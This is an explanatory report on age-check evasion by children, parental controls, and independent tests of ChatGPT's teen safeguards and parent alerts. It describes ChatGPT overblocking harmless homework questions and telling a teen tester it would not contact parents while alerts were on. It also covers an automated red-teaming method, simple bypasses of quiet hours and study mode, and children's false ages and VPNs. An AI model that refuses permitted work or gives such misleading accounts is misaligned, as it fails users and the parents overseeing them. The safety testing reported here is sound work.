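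The most detailed evidence on age checks is BMG Research's May 2026 survey of 2,299 children aged 11 to 17. It found that 39% had got past an age check, and another 14% had tried and failed. Older children were more likely to have succeeded (43%) than 11- and 12-year-olds (28%). Their methods were mostly simple. Of the children who had succeeded, 63% had pretended to be older, most commonly by giving a false date of birth. Half had learned how to do it from friends their own age.

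Another British survey, Ofcom's *Children's online experiences research report* (2026), came out the same month with a far lower figure. Only 5% of children said they had bypassed age gates, according to PocketGamer.biz's *Ofcom warns children remain exposed to online safety risks across platforms*. The two surveys must be measuring different things. BMG Research counted any check a child had ever got past, including a tick box. Many children wouldn't describe ticking a box as "bypassing an age gate", and Ofcom's 5% is not surprising if its respondents were thinking of face scans and identity checks. BMG's broader figure is probably more useful for chatbots, because a child may be able to avoid the teenage settings just by entering a false birthday.

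The California State Assembly reports that sign-ups for virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's location, rose by 1,400% within hours of Britain's age-check rules taking effect. BMG Research cites figures showing that the number of people using VPN apps each day roughly doubled to 1.5 million, then fell to 900,000 by November. Nobody knows how many of these users were children. In BMG's own survey, 10% of children had used a tool that changes their apparent location to get past an age check.

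Parents sometimes help children get past age checks. One in ten of the children who had got past a check had learned how from a parent or guardian. Ofcom found that 37% of parents would let their child have a social media profile before the minimum age, rising to half of parents of 10- to 12-year-olds. A false age misinforms the company even when a parent approves of it, and a parent who entered an adult's birth year to get a ten-year-old onto an app may not realise that this also removed the teenage settings.

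Among children who had got past an age check, 39% said that a notification to their parents would deter them, about as many as chose a permanent ban (40%) or a harder check (44%). People are bad at predicting their own behaviour, but these answers give some reason to think that notifying a parent when a teenager unlinks does some good, at least where it is safe to tell the parent.

### The claim that 40% of British teenagers evade supervision

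The California State Assembly's paper states that 40% of teenagers had taken "active steps to evade parental supervision" and that 68% knew of ways to do it. It attributes both figures to Ofcom's 2024 report.

For its 2025 *Children and Parents* report, Ofcom asked 13- to 17-year-olds about deleting their browsing history, using a browser's private mode, getting around controls that block sites or apps, and using a proxy server, which is an intermediary between a device and a website. It found that 68% knew how to do at least one of these, and 40% had done at least one. The equivalent figures in the 2024 report were 64% and 37%, for 12- to 17-year-olds. The 2024 report also contains a 40% figure, but that is the share of 8- to 17-year-olds who had given a false age.

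Ofcom calls these actions potentially risky because they can hide a child's activity from a parent. It didn't report why the teenagers did them, so the 40% may include harmless cases, such as using a private window to buy a parent a birthday present. The two most common actions were using private mode (24%) and deleting history (23%), so no more than 23% said they got around blocking controls, and the share may be much smaller. Ofcom warns that teenagers may under-report all four actions.

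So the 40% doesn't show that two in five British teenagers have evaded their parents. Nor does it say anything about chatbots.

### Bad design, or a decision?

Parents who don't use controls have often decided against them. Ipsos (2023) asked American parents why they didn't use such tools, and 60% said they trusted their children to make good decisions. Among British parents who knew about broadband filters, 43% told Ofcom they trusted their child to be sensible, and the same share preferred to supervise by talking and setting rules.

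Many of these families set limits without using software. In FOSI's survey, under half of parents used the built-in restrictions on most devices, but over two-thirds restricted their children's screen time, according to MadeForMums. Rose and Middling interviewed nine English children aged 9 to 12, each with a parent. All nine parents gave advice and set rules, and six of the families used technology to enforce limits. The sample was tiny and largely middle-class, but it shows how a family can use no parental control software and still set limits, such as taking the phone out of the bedroom at night.

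Parents may leave controls off because they trust their children, so a 1% adoption rate doesn't mean that the other 99% are neglectful. This argument is weaker for chatbots, because a parent can be right to trust a child and still have no reason to trust what a chatbot tells that child. Some non-users also never decided against the controls, since 29% of those in the Ipsos survey said they weren't aware of the tools.

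Few of the worried parents in the American Family Survey used restrictions, and this too is hard to explain as a considered choice. Some may have preferred to talk with their children, but Christopher Karpowitz, a political scientist who works on the survey, said he was unsure why so few used restrictions. FOSI suggests that parents may be overwhelmed by the variety of controls, which seems at least as likely as indifference.

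If poor design discourages parents from using controls, simpler controls or a well-timed prompt should increase use, but there is little evidence for this. Among British parents whose child had told them about something upsetting online, the share who responded by setting up filters or controls rose from 23% in 2023 to 34% in 2024, which shows that parents will act when something prompts them. Use of built-in device controls by parents of six- and seven-year-olds also rose, from 36% to 50%, but Ofcom doesn't say whether the controls had become easier to use.

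When a child asks for an app such as Instagram, FOSI advises parents to say yes on condition that the child first shows how they will set up the privacy settings (Fortune (2025)). That also saves the parent from having to find them. Parent Zone's *Empowered or overwhelmed* (2026) notes that the British government is consulting on "simpler parental controls", but gives no figure for how many more families would use them.

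OpenAI could quite easily invite a random half of new teenage users to link a parent when they sign up, leave the other half to find the setting themselves, and publish how many in each group were still linked three months later.

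## Testing whether filters and alerts work

Nora's mother linked their accounts, and Nora hasn't unlinked them. Nora's protection now depends on a filter that should block harmful answers and a system that should detect dangerous conversations and alert her mother. Her mother can't easily check either one, because she can't read the chats and wouldn't know if an alert failed to arrive. Researchers test both by posing as children. A University of Texas team did this with ChatGPT's parental controls in a January 2026 paper, and Common Sense Media did the same in an assessment in October of that year. In both tests, the filters worked better than the alerts.

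### How to test a safeguard

A tester opens an account with a child's age and links it to a parent account whose inbox the tester can watch. The link has to be fully active before the test starts, because otherwise an alert may be missing only because the accounts weren't linked yet. The tester then sends prompts written in advance, so that someone else can send the same ones to the next version of the chatbot.

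Each prompt needs several runs in new chats because a chatbot can answer the same prompt differently each time. If a safeguard fails one time in ten, a single run will usually miss the failure, but 20 runs have an 88% chance of showing it at least once.

The test also needs harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones, such as a homework question about anatomy. Without them, a filter that refused everything would get a perfect score. Sending the same prompts from an account without parental controls shows how much protection the controls add beyond what every user gets.

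The Texas paper, *Evaluating the Effectiveness of OpenAI's Parental Control System* (Ersoz, Afroogh and colleagues, 2026), used four measures. The table applies them to an invented test with 40 conversations on risky subjects and 20 harmless questions.

| Measure | What it counts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Notification rate | Conversations that lead to an alert to the parent | 6 of 40, or 15% |
| Leak-through rate | Conversations in which the chatbot gives an inappropriate answer | 4 of 40, or 10% |
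| Overblocking rate | Harmless questions that the chatbot refuses or answers only in heavily censored form | 5 of 20, or 25% |
| On-screen intervention rate | Conversations in which the child sees a warning or a safer version of the answer | 18 of 40, or 45% |

The notification rate doesn't show whether the system flagged the right conversations. Suppose only eight of the 40 conversations were serious enough for an alert. If all six alerts came from those eight, the system caught 75% of what it should have caught, even though its notification rate was 15%. If all six came from other conversations, it missed every serious one and raised six false alarms. A tester therefore has to decide in advance which conversations should trigger an alert.

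### Alerts for some dangers and not others

Ersoz and colleagues tested seven risk areas: physical harm, pornography, privacy violations, health advice, fraud, hate speech and malware. To build a collection of prompts, they first had Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, write opening questions for each area and age group in a child's voice, often with a cover story such as homework. A program sent each question to the model behind ChatGPT, scored the answer and kept rewording the question until the model gave an inappropriate answer or 15 rewordings had failed. The researchers adapted this method from security research, where one model searches for weaknesses in another.

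In the second phase, people typed these prompts, with small wording changes, into the ordinary ChatGPT website, using a child's account with parental controls on. They recorded what appeared on the screen and when any alert reached the linked parent's email.

Ersoz and colleagues used ChatGPT 5 to grade the answers as acceptable, borderline or unacceptable, and calibrated it against human ratings of a 10% sample. People then reviewed every answer it marked as harmful, but only a tenth of those it passed. The researchers acknowledge that a model may share the blind spots of the model it is grading.

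The parent's inbox received no alerts about privacy violations, fraud, hate speech or malware. Physical harm triggered alerts most often, while pornography and some health questions triggered them intermittently. The current model let few inappropriate answers through, mostly medical advice unsuitable for minors and sexual content that avoided explicit words. Two older models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, let more through.

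Overblocking was common. ChatGPT refused homework questions about anatomy, historical analysis that quoted slurs, and requests for advice on how not to get hacked, most often when the prompt contained a suspicious keyword. Parents got no notice of these refusals, so a mother might think the filter was working well while her son couldn't get help with his biology homework.

Ersoz and colleagues state only the 0% rate in the text. They show the others in a colour-coded chart and don't say how many conversations they ran in each area. That number matters even where the rate was 0%. If they ran ten conversations about fraud and got no alerts, the true alert rate could be as high as 26% at the usual 95% confidence level, compared with 3% if they ran 100.

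OpenAI had never promised alerts about fraud, hate speech or malware, so it probably left them out by choice rather than through a malfunction. Ersoz and colleagues list this as a possible explanation and recommend letting parents choose which subjects trigger an alert. Their warning still matters to parents who assume that "safety notifications" cover anything unsafe.

In the paper's three worked examples, warnings and parent alerts did not consistently match each other or the rating of the chatbot's answer. After a prompt about physical harm, the supposed 10- to 12-year-old saw a warning and the parent got an alert within four minutes, although the grading model rated the answer acceptable. A health question from a supposed 13- to 15-year-old got a borderline answer and triggered an alert after 12 minutes, but no warning. A question about someone else's private information also got a borderline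 answer, but no warning or alert.

The study's introduction describes a comparison of ChatGPT with parental controls off and on, but the results cover only the account with controls on, so the study can't show how much the controls added. Ersoz gives a contact address at Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, but public research grants and a University of Texas programme funded the work.

### ChatGPT before and after the teen version

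Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute was able to compare ChatGPT before and after OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026. Its testers had posed as teenagers on ChatGPT from 13 July to 17 August. They ran the same prompts again between 25 August and 28 September, after checking that their accounts had the new version. They sent more than 4,000 prompts, about half in each round.

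In the first round, the testers used paid accounts, some for supposed 13-year-olds with a linked parent and others for supposed 17-year-olds without one. In the second round, they added free accounts, more ages between 13 and 17, and several accounts registered to 19-year-olds to test age prediction. They mostly kept the default settings.

Some protections worked well. ChatGPT refused every request for romantic or sexual roleplay in both rounds. It generally didn't provide self-harm methods or plans for restricting food. In the eating-disorder conversations, it recognised signs of physical danger and repeatedly urged a supposed 13-year-old to tell her mother and see a pediatrician. The institute's clinical reviewers judged much of its crisis advice sound, and in some areas better than before the launch.

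The limits were weaker when a request was less direct. ChatGPT turned down romantic advances, but when testers wrote as if they were already a couple, it answered as the partner. It also said it would not act out a violent scene, then wrote one anyway. Its friendly manner hardly changed after the launch. When a tester mentioned that friends were worried about how much the tester talked to ChatGPT, it answered "You don't have to stop talking to me" in both rounds.

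For the crisis tests, three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of 390 mental health prompts called for a crisis resource. The testers then recorded what ChatGPT's answers to those prompts contained.

| What the answer contained | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referral to a specific medical or mental health professional | 68% | 58% |
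| Any resource: a hotline, a professional or a general medical service | 77% | 74% |
| Encouragement to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |

The claim that ChatGPT missed more than one in four warranted crisis referrals comes from the 74% figure. The drop from 77% is only about six of the 201 prompts, so it is weak evidence that the teen version was worse at making referrals overall. The fall in hotline referrals is more worrying, though the change varied a lot by subject. The share of answers with a hotline fell from 63% to 3% on depression and from 88% to 77% on suicide and self-harm, but rose from 4% to 58% on substance use.

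ChatGPT also stopped asking most of its safety questions, such as whether the teenager felt faint right then. Before the launch, nearly every answer to the 201 prompts contained a question, but only 13% did afterwards. Answers were about half as long but harder to read, with the reading level on matched prompts rising from roughly eighth grade to tenth grade. The closest thing to a harmless control was a set of 30 prompts about ADHD. The psychiatrists judged that none of these needed a crisis resource, but ChatGPT gave one for 27 of them. A teenager who keeps seeing unnecessary referrals may stop reading them.

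The controls on time and homework were easy to get around. Quiet hours blocked ChatGPT until a tester changed the device's time zone. During a parent's study hours, a button offering to show the answer appeared in 43% of replies, and when a tester deleted the study prefix, ChatGPT completed every assignment. With study mode off, it showed a homework reminder in 91% of the 80 runs but did the homework in all of them. OpenAI told Axios that it had designed study hours to be flexible, after consulting education experts and teenagers (Fried, 2026, *ChatGPT for Teens isn't safe enough, Common Sense says*). That is a reasonable design for a tutor, but a parent who sets a schedule may expect it to be enforced.

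The testers saw only two break reminders in nearly 2,000 prompts, each in a single chat with more than 150 messages. They saw none in three-hour sessions spread over several chats, so a teenager who opens a new chat for each subject might never see one.

The institute acknowledges that the model behind ChatGPT may have changed between the rounds, which makes it hard to tell what effect the teen version had. OpenAI's system card (a published safety report on a model), *GPT-5.6* (2026), shows that the company replaced ChatGPT's everyday models with new ones on 6 August, before the first round had ended. The institute also didn't measure how often its raters agreed, and it didn't test voice chats, image generation or group chats.

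Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" for under-18s and called on OpenAI to keep teenagers off it for now. According to its *How we conduct AI risk assessments*, a severe harm that happens often enough can decide the rating, however well the product does elsewhere. The current minimum for detecting clear crisis disclosures is 95%, and ChatGPT fell below it on suicide and self-harm, on psychosis and mania, and on disordered eating. A parent can accept those findings and still disagree about what level of risk is unacceptable.

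### Four alerts, not two

News reports oversimplified the alert results. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) gives the correct count for one part of the testing, which used a single linked account after the launch. The testers received four alerts overall.

| Linked accounts | Prompts sent | Prompts that called for a crisis resource | Alerts |
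|---|---|---|---|
| One 13-year-old's account, before launch | 990 | 541 | 2 |
| Another 13-year-old's account, after launch | 450 | 251 | 2 |
| More than a dozen new accounts, in a separate test | One conversation each, from under 5 minutes to an hour | Every conversation contained an explicit disclosure | 0 |

The institute reports two alerts in 450 prompts but not how many separate conversations met OpenAI's own conditions for an alert, so we can't calculate how often OpenAI missed a case. We can't use all 450 prompts as the total, because many were about conditions such as ADHD and psychosis, which OpenAI's alerts don't cover, and 199 didn't call for any crisis resource. OpenAI may also send one alert about a long conversation instead of one for every message.

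Alerts came faster after the launch. Before it, one alert came three hours after the first crisis-level message and the other came three days after it, though the later alert could have been a response to a more recent conversation. After the launch, an alert about suicide and self-harm and another about disordered eating each came within an hour of testing on the subject. The testers continued testing both subjects but received no further alerts, so a parent who got the first alert might think the danger had passed.

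The separate test was meant to find out how much it takes to set off an alert. The testers created free accounts with no chat history, linked each to a parent, and played four teenagers aged 13 to 17 in crises involving suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. They were explicit from the first few exchanges, but no alert arrived, even after an hour-long conversation.

The institute concluded that alerts depend on weeks of accumulated history and not on how serious a message is, but the evidence for this is weak. The two accounts that produced alerts had longer histories, but they also differed from the others in three ways, any of which could explain the result. They had been in use for weeks, so their links had plenty of time to become active. They were paid accounts rather than free ones, and they had given OpenAI's system hundreds of chances to flag something. A better test would link all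 the accounts, wait a day, give half of them a history of homework chats and the other half a history of sensitive chats, and then hold the same crisis conversation on each.

Part of the test may also have been run before one kind of alert was active. OpenAI announced alerts for disordered eating on 18 August but did not switch them on until 10 September, so conversations about eating disorders before then could not have triggered one. Parents who read the announcement had no way of knowing about the delay either, and could have relied for three weeks on an alert that was not yet working.

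### What OpenAI disputes, and what the test still shows

OpenAI objected mainly to how the testers had linked the accounts. According to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026), the company said the findings were inaccurate because most of the testing might have been over before the parental controls became active. A representative told Tech Times UK that linking can take several hours because OpenAI checks the adult's identity to avoid connecting a teenager to the wrong adult.

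The institute checked its records and found that some accounts had been linked for less than the roughly three hours OpenAI says it needs, and others for longer. Tom Siegel, who runs the institute, said "several" of the accounts linked for longer still produced no alerts, according to NPR's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026). The institute hasn't published the exact number.

Even a few such accounts are informative. If three of them had been linked for long enough, and OpenAI's system caught nine in ten explicit disclosures, it would miss all three only about once in a thousand tests. If it caught half, it would miss all three once in eight. So the test gives good reason to doubt that alerts are highly reliable on new accounts, but it can't show that they hardly ever work. This assumes that the misses were independent and that the conversations met OpenAI's conditions, which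 seems likely for the explicit ones about suicide and self-harm.

OpenAI's objection also confirms that a parent who sets up the link one evening because they are worried about their child may get no alerts until the next day. OpenAI added the three-hour requirement to its help pages only after reviewing the assessment. A test button like the one on a smoke alarm would show that the link is active and that alerts reach the right phone, though not that the system can recognise a crisis.

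The dispute over linking doesn't affect the findings on crisis referrals, roleplay or homework, since ChatGPT's answers don't depend on whether an alert can reach a parent. OpenAI disputes the referral findings on other grounds. Fried reports that, according to OpenAI's larger-scale data, ChatGPT showed hotline resources to under-18s more often during the period. Both could be right, because the testers sent the same prompts twice, while OpenAI tracked real users, who may have raised more crises once school started. OpenAI could help settle the matter by publishing the share of real crisis conversations that included a hotline.

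The two sides also disagree about age prediction. The testers sent about 1,000 prompts from the 19-year-olds' accounts over seven days, but Fried reports that OpenAI's system can take up to two weeks to reach a decision. OpenAI says it gives users some extra protection in the meantime. The test shows that a 13-year-old who signs up as an adult can spend a week without the full teen protections, but it was too short to show that the system would never have applied them.

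Common Sense Media receives money from OpenAI, whose product it tested, and from other technology companies, according to ABC News. *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* discloses that makers of some products the institute evaluates help to fund it. OpenAI also names Common Sense Media when presenting the teen safety policies it offers to other developers. Money from OpenAI would more likely make the institute lenient than harsh, which makes the critical findings a little more credible. But Common Sense Media also campaigns on children's online safety, and alarming results draw attention to a campaign. OpenAI saw a draft and could correct facts, but it had no say over the conclusions.

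### OpenAI's own under-18 scores

OpenAI began publishing safety scores for under-18s in August 2026. Its tests use difficult conversations based on real ones and check whether the model's answers follow the stricter rules for teenagers. A score of 1 would mean that no answer broke them. The table compares the everyday ChatGPT model from June with GPT-5.6 Sol, one of its two replacements.

| Subject | GPT-5.5 Instant (June) | GPT-5.6 Sol (August) |
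|---|---|---|
| Age-restricted goods and dangerous challenges | 0.725 | 0.865 |
| Sexual content | 0.962 | 0.971 |
| Eating disorders | 0.635 | 0.808 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.937 | 0.921 |
| Self-harm | 0.977 | 0.987 |
| Gore | 0.832 | 0.872 |

About one in five answers on eating disorders broke the rules even after the update. OpenAI deliberately chose hard cases, so this is not an estimate of the failure rate in real conversations. The company reports no statistically significant differences between the models. The rise in the eating-disorder score from 0.635 to 0.808 would normally be significant with more than about 50 independent conversations, so that test may have been small.

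In a separate test, not limited to teenagers, OpenAI had simulated users press the models on self-harm over long conversations. Teenagers who confide in a chatbot night after night have conversations more like these than like a single hard question. The share of answers that broke the rules rose from 3.3% with the June model to 9.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI saw no such increase in a trial with real users and said it would look into the discrepancy.

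OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, reports that the model scored better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six subjects, with the largest gains on eating disorders and on age-restricted goods and challenges. OpenAI ran these tests with its under-18 protections in place. It released more models in October and November, so the September scores may not apply to the ChatGPT that teenagers use now.

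OpenAI and the institute measured different things, so their results conflict less than they appear to. OpenAI checks whether an answer breaks its rules, and on self-harm its models almost always pass. The institute also found that ChatGPT rarely helped anyone hurt themselves, but it criticised the answers for omitting things such as a hotline or a question about whether the teenager was safe. OpenAI's under-18 scores also don't measure whether a parent gets an alert, whether OpenAI has recognised the user as a teenager, or how often the stricter rules block harmless homework.

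### Tests of other chatbots

Independent evidence on other chatbots' teen protections is less complete. Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025) rated the leading chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, unacceptable for supporting teenagers' mental health. It found that they had improved at responding to explicit mentions of suicide and self-harm but handled other conditions badly. The testers worked with a Stanford University mental health lab, according to the California School Boards Association's *Risk assessment finds AI chatbots aren't good for addressing teens' mental health*. Common Sense Media also asked the companies to fix safeguards that weaken during long conversations, where OpenAI's August model also did worse.

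That assessment looked at how chatbots respond to teenagers in distress, not at whether parents get alerts. There seems to be no public test of alerts from Gemini or Meta AI comparable to the one for ChatGPT. Meta's alerts about AI conversations only began reaching parents in autumn 2026, so outsiders have had little time to test them. Claude isn't designed for under-18s, as Axios' *Chatbots pose unique risks to teens* (2024) noted, so it had no teen version for testers to compare.

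A label such as "kids mode" is little evidence that a chatbot is safe for children unless someone has tested it. Common Sense Media tested Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, with teenagers' accounts and found unacceptable risks in every mode, including Kids Mode. It also found that Sora, OpenAI's video app, gave parents no alerts about worrying material, although OpenAI already offered them for ChatGPT.

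Ratings from different years may not be comparable. Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT a "moderate risk" for teenagers in 2025, according to CBS News, then a high risk that October and an unacceptable risk in October 2026. ChatGPT changed over that time, but the tests also became longer and stricter. The institute warns against using the last two ratings to measure how the product changed.

### Test accounts are not children

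Both teams used adults and software to imitate children, because asking real children to describe a suicidal crisis to a chatbot would be unethical. Ersoz and colleagues acknowledge that no child development specialist checked the questions Claude wrote and that they didn't compare them with real children's messages. Children misspell words, repeat themselves, change the subject and appeal to the chatbot's sympathy. The program also kept rewording its questions until something got through or it ran out of attempts, so the leak-through rate applies more to a determined teenager than to one asking an ordinary homework question.

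The institute's teenagers were unusual in another way, since each disclosed a crisis within an hour on a new account. A real teenager might use ChatGPT for algebra for six months, then write one sentence about not wanting to be here, followed by another algebra question. If OpenAI's system misses explicit disclosures, it will probably miss many hints like this too. But months of ordinary use might also make a sudden change in mood easier for the system to detect. The tests don't show which effect is stronger.

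Tests with simulated teenagers are still useful for finding faults. If deleting a prefix switches off study mode for a tester, it will do so for a 14-year-old. But these tests are much less useful for estimating how often safeguards fail in ordinary homes. Only OpenAI can make that estimate possible, by giving an independent auditor access to a random sample of real conversations with names removed. The auditor would decide which ones should have led to an alert, then check whether OpenAI had sent one.

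Parents can test a few settings themselves, such as whether quiet hours start on time. Faking a crisis on their child's account is a bad way to test the alerts, because it could send OpenAI's reviewers a false report and leave misleading details in ChatGPT's memory of the child.

### When silence reassures

A missed alert can leave a child worse off than if the company had never promised one. A mother who has been told that OpenAI will contact her in an emergency may take its silence as a sign that all is well, and ask her daughter how she is less often than she would without alerts.

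Suppose that parents without alerts discover 40% of serious crises by asking and paying attention. After linking accounts, they pay less attention and discover only 10% of the crises that the alerts miss. Parents will then learn of 28% of all crises if the alerts catch 20%, and 55% if the alerts catch half. With these invented numbers, alerts have to catch a third of crises to make up for the lost attention.

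No published study seems to have measured whether parents relax in this way. Some may become more watchful, because setting up the link makes them think about the danger. Either way, parents need to know roughly how often alerts fail, and OpenAI hasn't published a figure. A specialist service can apparently respond faster. When the institute tested mental health apps designed for teenagers, similar disclosures led to a phone call to a parent or guardian within 15 minutes. Those apps have far fewer users than ChatGPT, which makes calling parents much easier.

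The chatbot's answers can also falsely reassure parents. On accounts registered to 19-year-olds, ChatGPT adjusted its replies to suit a 13-year-old, and a parent who saw this could reasonably conclude that the teen protections were on. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026) argues that OpenAI's marketing adds to the danger by giving parents false confidence.

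Teenagers can also misunderstand how alerts work. On 17 September, ChatGPT told a tester posing as a 16-year-old that it wouldn't contact the teenager's parents, although the account was linked and alerts were on. This was narrowly true because OpenAI, not the chatbot, sends the alerts, but a 16-year-old is unlikely to see the difference when a parent receives one.

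## Choosing between restricting, watching and talking, and what each achieves

ChatGPT's alerts aren't reliable enough for parents to rely on them alone to keep a child safe, so parents still have to decide how much to restrict chatbot use, watch it and talk about it. Researchers who studied the same choices for television, the web and social media have usually found only small differences between children whose parents do a lot of restricting, watching or talking and children whose parents do little. Hardly any of this research covers chatbots.

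### Four strategies, and how families mix them

Restriction means setting rules or technical limits on when, for how long or for what purpose a child uses something. Leila, the 14-year-old who sometimes uses ChatGPT in bed, can't open it after 9.30 p.m. because her mother has set quiet hours. Supervision means checking what the child does, as when Leila's mother looks at the list of topics Leila has raised with Meta AI. Discussion means talking with the child about the chatbot. Leila's mother might ask what ChatGPT tells her when she can't sleep, and point out that it has never met the friends it comments on. Shared use means using the chatbot together, such as to plan a weekend trip and then check whether the trains it suggests exist.

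Researchers call these approaches restrictive mediation, monitoring, active or enabling mediation, and co-use, but they don't all classify them the same way. *Parental mediation and the use of social networks* (Sevilla-Fernández, Díaz-López and colleagues, 2025) puts technical tools and monitoring in the same category as conversation. Other researchers count software limits as restriction, so the same filter can be "enabling" in one review and "restrictive" in another.

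The parents whom Rose and Middling interviewed switched between strategies to suit the situation. In eight of the nine families, the child also limited their own social media use, for example by keeping the phone on silent. Researchers who ask only what parents do will attribute some of the effect of children's own limits to the parents.

### Time and risk

*Reducing Harm From Media* (Chen and Shi, 2019) pooled the results of 52 studies with 74,159 participants. Restriction did more than discussion to reduce the time children spent on media, while discussion and shared use did more than restriction to reduce how often children ran into media-related risks, such as cyberbullying.

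Later papers have muddled this result. Rose and Middling cite the meta-analysis as showing that mediation, "especially restrictive mediation", reduces potential harm from digital media, which matches the original only if "harm" means time spent online. In their introduction, Sevilla-Fernández and colleagues appear to cite a single meta-analysis for two conflicting claims, that restriction does more to cut time and that discussion does. According to the original, limits are the better choice for a child who is online too long, and conversation for a child who might run into something harmful. A parent who read only the later summaries could easily conclude that blocking is the best protection against everything.

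Neither strategy seems to make a large difference. An earlier set of three meta-analyses, covering 57 studies, examined how parents' strategies relate to children's media use, aggression, substance use and sexual behaviour. The correlation between restriction and these outcomes was −0.06, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. If we split children into a more restricted half and a less restricted half, a correlation of this size would mean that about 48% of the more restricted children had an above-average level of some problem, compared with 52% of the less restricted.

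Discussion had no significant relationship with the outcomes overall, though it was associated with slightly less aggression (−0.08). Watching together was associated with slightly more of the outcomes (a correlation of 0.09), but this may only mean that children who watch a lot also watch more with their parents.

A newer meta-analysis pools 639 results from 88 studies. Its conference summary, *Meta-Analysis of the Associations between Digital Parenting and Children's Positive Digital Well-being*, gives only part of the results and focuses on the benefits children get from technology. Positive mediation, which is broadly guidance and encouragement, was more strongly linked to these benefits than negative mediation or shared use. The researchers were surprised that the child's age made no difference to the links. Age had mattered in Chen and Shi's analysis.

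The published version, by Tan and colleagues, found that shared use protected best against negative outcomes, according to Wang (2026), in *Parental mediation profiles across six European countries*. It concludes that no single approach improves every part of a child's digital life. Sevilla-Fernández and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in a review of 32 studies of social networks. Restriction did somewhat better at limiting time and risks, but they could not tell whether one strategy or a combination works best. They also found no studies of whether parents' strategies affect the benefits children get from social networks, so this research could still count a rule as a success if it cut a lonely teenager off from friends.

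The strategies may also have different effects on the family. *How parental mediation relates to digital device use in primary and secondary school students* found that restriction was associated with less device use, while discussion and shared use were associated with better interaction between parents and children.

### Teenagers in six countries

Wang looked at how parents combine strategies, using surveys of teenagers in Estonia, Finland, Germany, Italy, Poland and Portugal each spring from 2021 to 2023. The 9,881 teenagers who answered questions about their parents in at least one year rated how true it was that their parents set rules about internet use, talked with them about what they did online and helped when something bothered them, among other things.

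The teenagers fell into three groups. In the first survey, 40% described parents who set few rules and seldom talked with them, 35% described a moderate amount of both, and 24% described many rules and a fair amount of conversation. No group had strict parents who seldom talked. The table shows each group's scores on four-point scales in that survey.

| Outcome | Hands-off parents | Moderate rules and conversation | Many rules and more conversation |
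|---|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction | 3.26 | 3.43 | 3.47 |
| Negative feelings | 2.48 | 2.41 | 2.27 |
| Support from family | 3.45 | 3.53 | 3.57 |
| Support from friends | 3.22 | 3.26 | 3.31 |

The largest gap in life satisfaction, 0.21 points, is about three-tenths of the typical spread between teenagers. The parenting group explained 0.8% to 2.3% of the differences between teenagers on the outcomes Wang measured. For comparison, Wang cites an analysis of 16 European countries in which family environment and socioeconomic status accounted for 43% of the variation in life satisfaction, and enabling mediation for 1%.

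Teenagers with moderately involved parents did about as well on life satisfaction and family support as those with the most involved parents, and both groups did better than those with hands-off parents. Wang concludes that having some involvement matters more than having a great deal of it. But the moderate group is not reliably defined, since only about a third of its members stayed in it when Wang sorted the teenagers by a different statistical method.

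None of these outcomes is an online harm either. A teenager can be satisfied with life, feel supported at home and still get dangerous dieting advice from a chatbot.

Parents became less involved as the teenagers got older. In Wang's model, 36% of teenagers had hands-off parents in the first year and 54% did two years later, with the same trend in every country. Of the teenagers who described hands-off parents one year, about 93% did so again the next, and only about 2% reported many rules and more conversation. Wang therefore recommends reaching families when children are 10 to 13, which is roughly when they get their first phone and before most can have their own ChatGPT account.

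The trend is less alarming than Wang's label "disengaged" suggests, since most 17-year-olds should have fewer rules than they had at 14. The pandemic may also have raised parents' involvement in 2021 or worn them out afterwards. Only 42% of the teenagers in the first year's analysis were still in the study in the third.

### What the software adds

Most of these studies cover everything parents do, including conversation at dinner, but a 2023 review focused on parental control tools. It included 40 studies published from 2010 to early 2021, 30 of which reported outcomes for children or families.

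| What the studies reported | Number of studies |
|---|---|
| A benefit, such as less exposure to sexual content | 17 |
| No change | 12 |
| Lost opportunities, such as less freedom to socialise online | 6 |
| Harm, such as more family conflict or less trust | 8 |

The numbers add up to more than 30 because some studies reported several kinds of result. Counting studies gives a handful of interviews the same weight as a large survey, so 17 against 12 doesn't mean that controls usually work.

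The benefits of parental controls were mostly small. In one European survey, filters were associated with less exposure to sexual content but explained less than 0.5% of the variation, and in the UK they made no difference. In an American study of adolescent girls with a history of maltreatment, parents' safety efforts were associated with less exposure to sexual content and fewer offline meetings with people met online, but control software alone was not. In a Latvian study that followed children for a year, those whose parents used controls were more likely to develop compulsive internet use, while those with clear rules and a good relationship with their parents were less likely to.

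Only one of the 30 studies compared children's experiences before and after their families used controls, and it found no effect. Twenty were surveys, which mostly measured the controls and the outcomes at the same time. The reviewers concluded that the evidence doesn't support relying on controls alone, though parents valued them as one part of a broader approach. This seems right, but there is too little before-and-after evidence to say that controls don't work.

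### Meta's Project MYST

Meta studied this question with the University of Chicago in a survey called Project MYST (Meta and Youth Social Emotional Trends), which it didn't publish. The survey asked roughly 1,000 teenagers and their parents about their social media habits.

The study became known in February 2026, during a trial in Los Angeles. A 20-year-old woman identified as Kaley was suing Meta and YouTube over features she said had addicted her as a child. Her lawyer, Mark Lanier, told the jury the study had found that parents were powerless to stop their children's addiction, according to Delouya and Duffy in *Instagram chief denies social media can be ‘clinically addictive’ in landmark case*.

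The passages that reporters quoted are much narrower. ProPakistani's *Research Shows Parental Control Does Not Help Social Media Addicted Kids* (2026) reports that the study found parental and household factors had "little association with teens’ reported levels of attentiveness to their social media use". The Mainstream's *Meta internal study indicates parental supervision may not reduce teen social media* (2026) adds that supervision had no association with teenagers' "attentiveness or capability".

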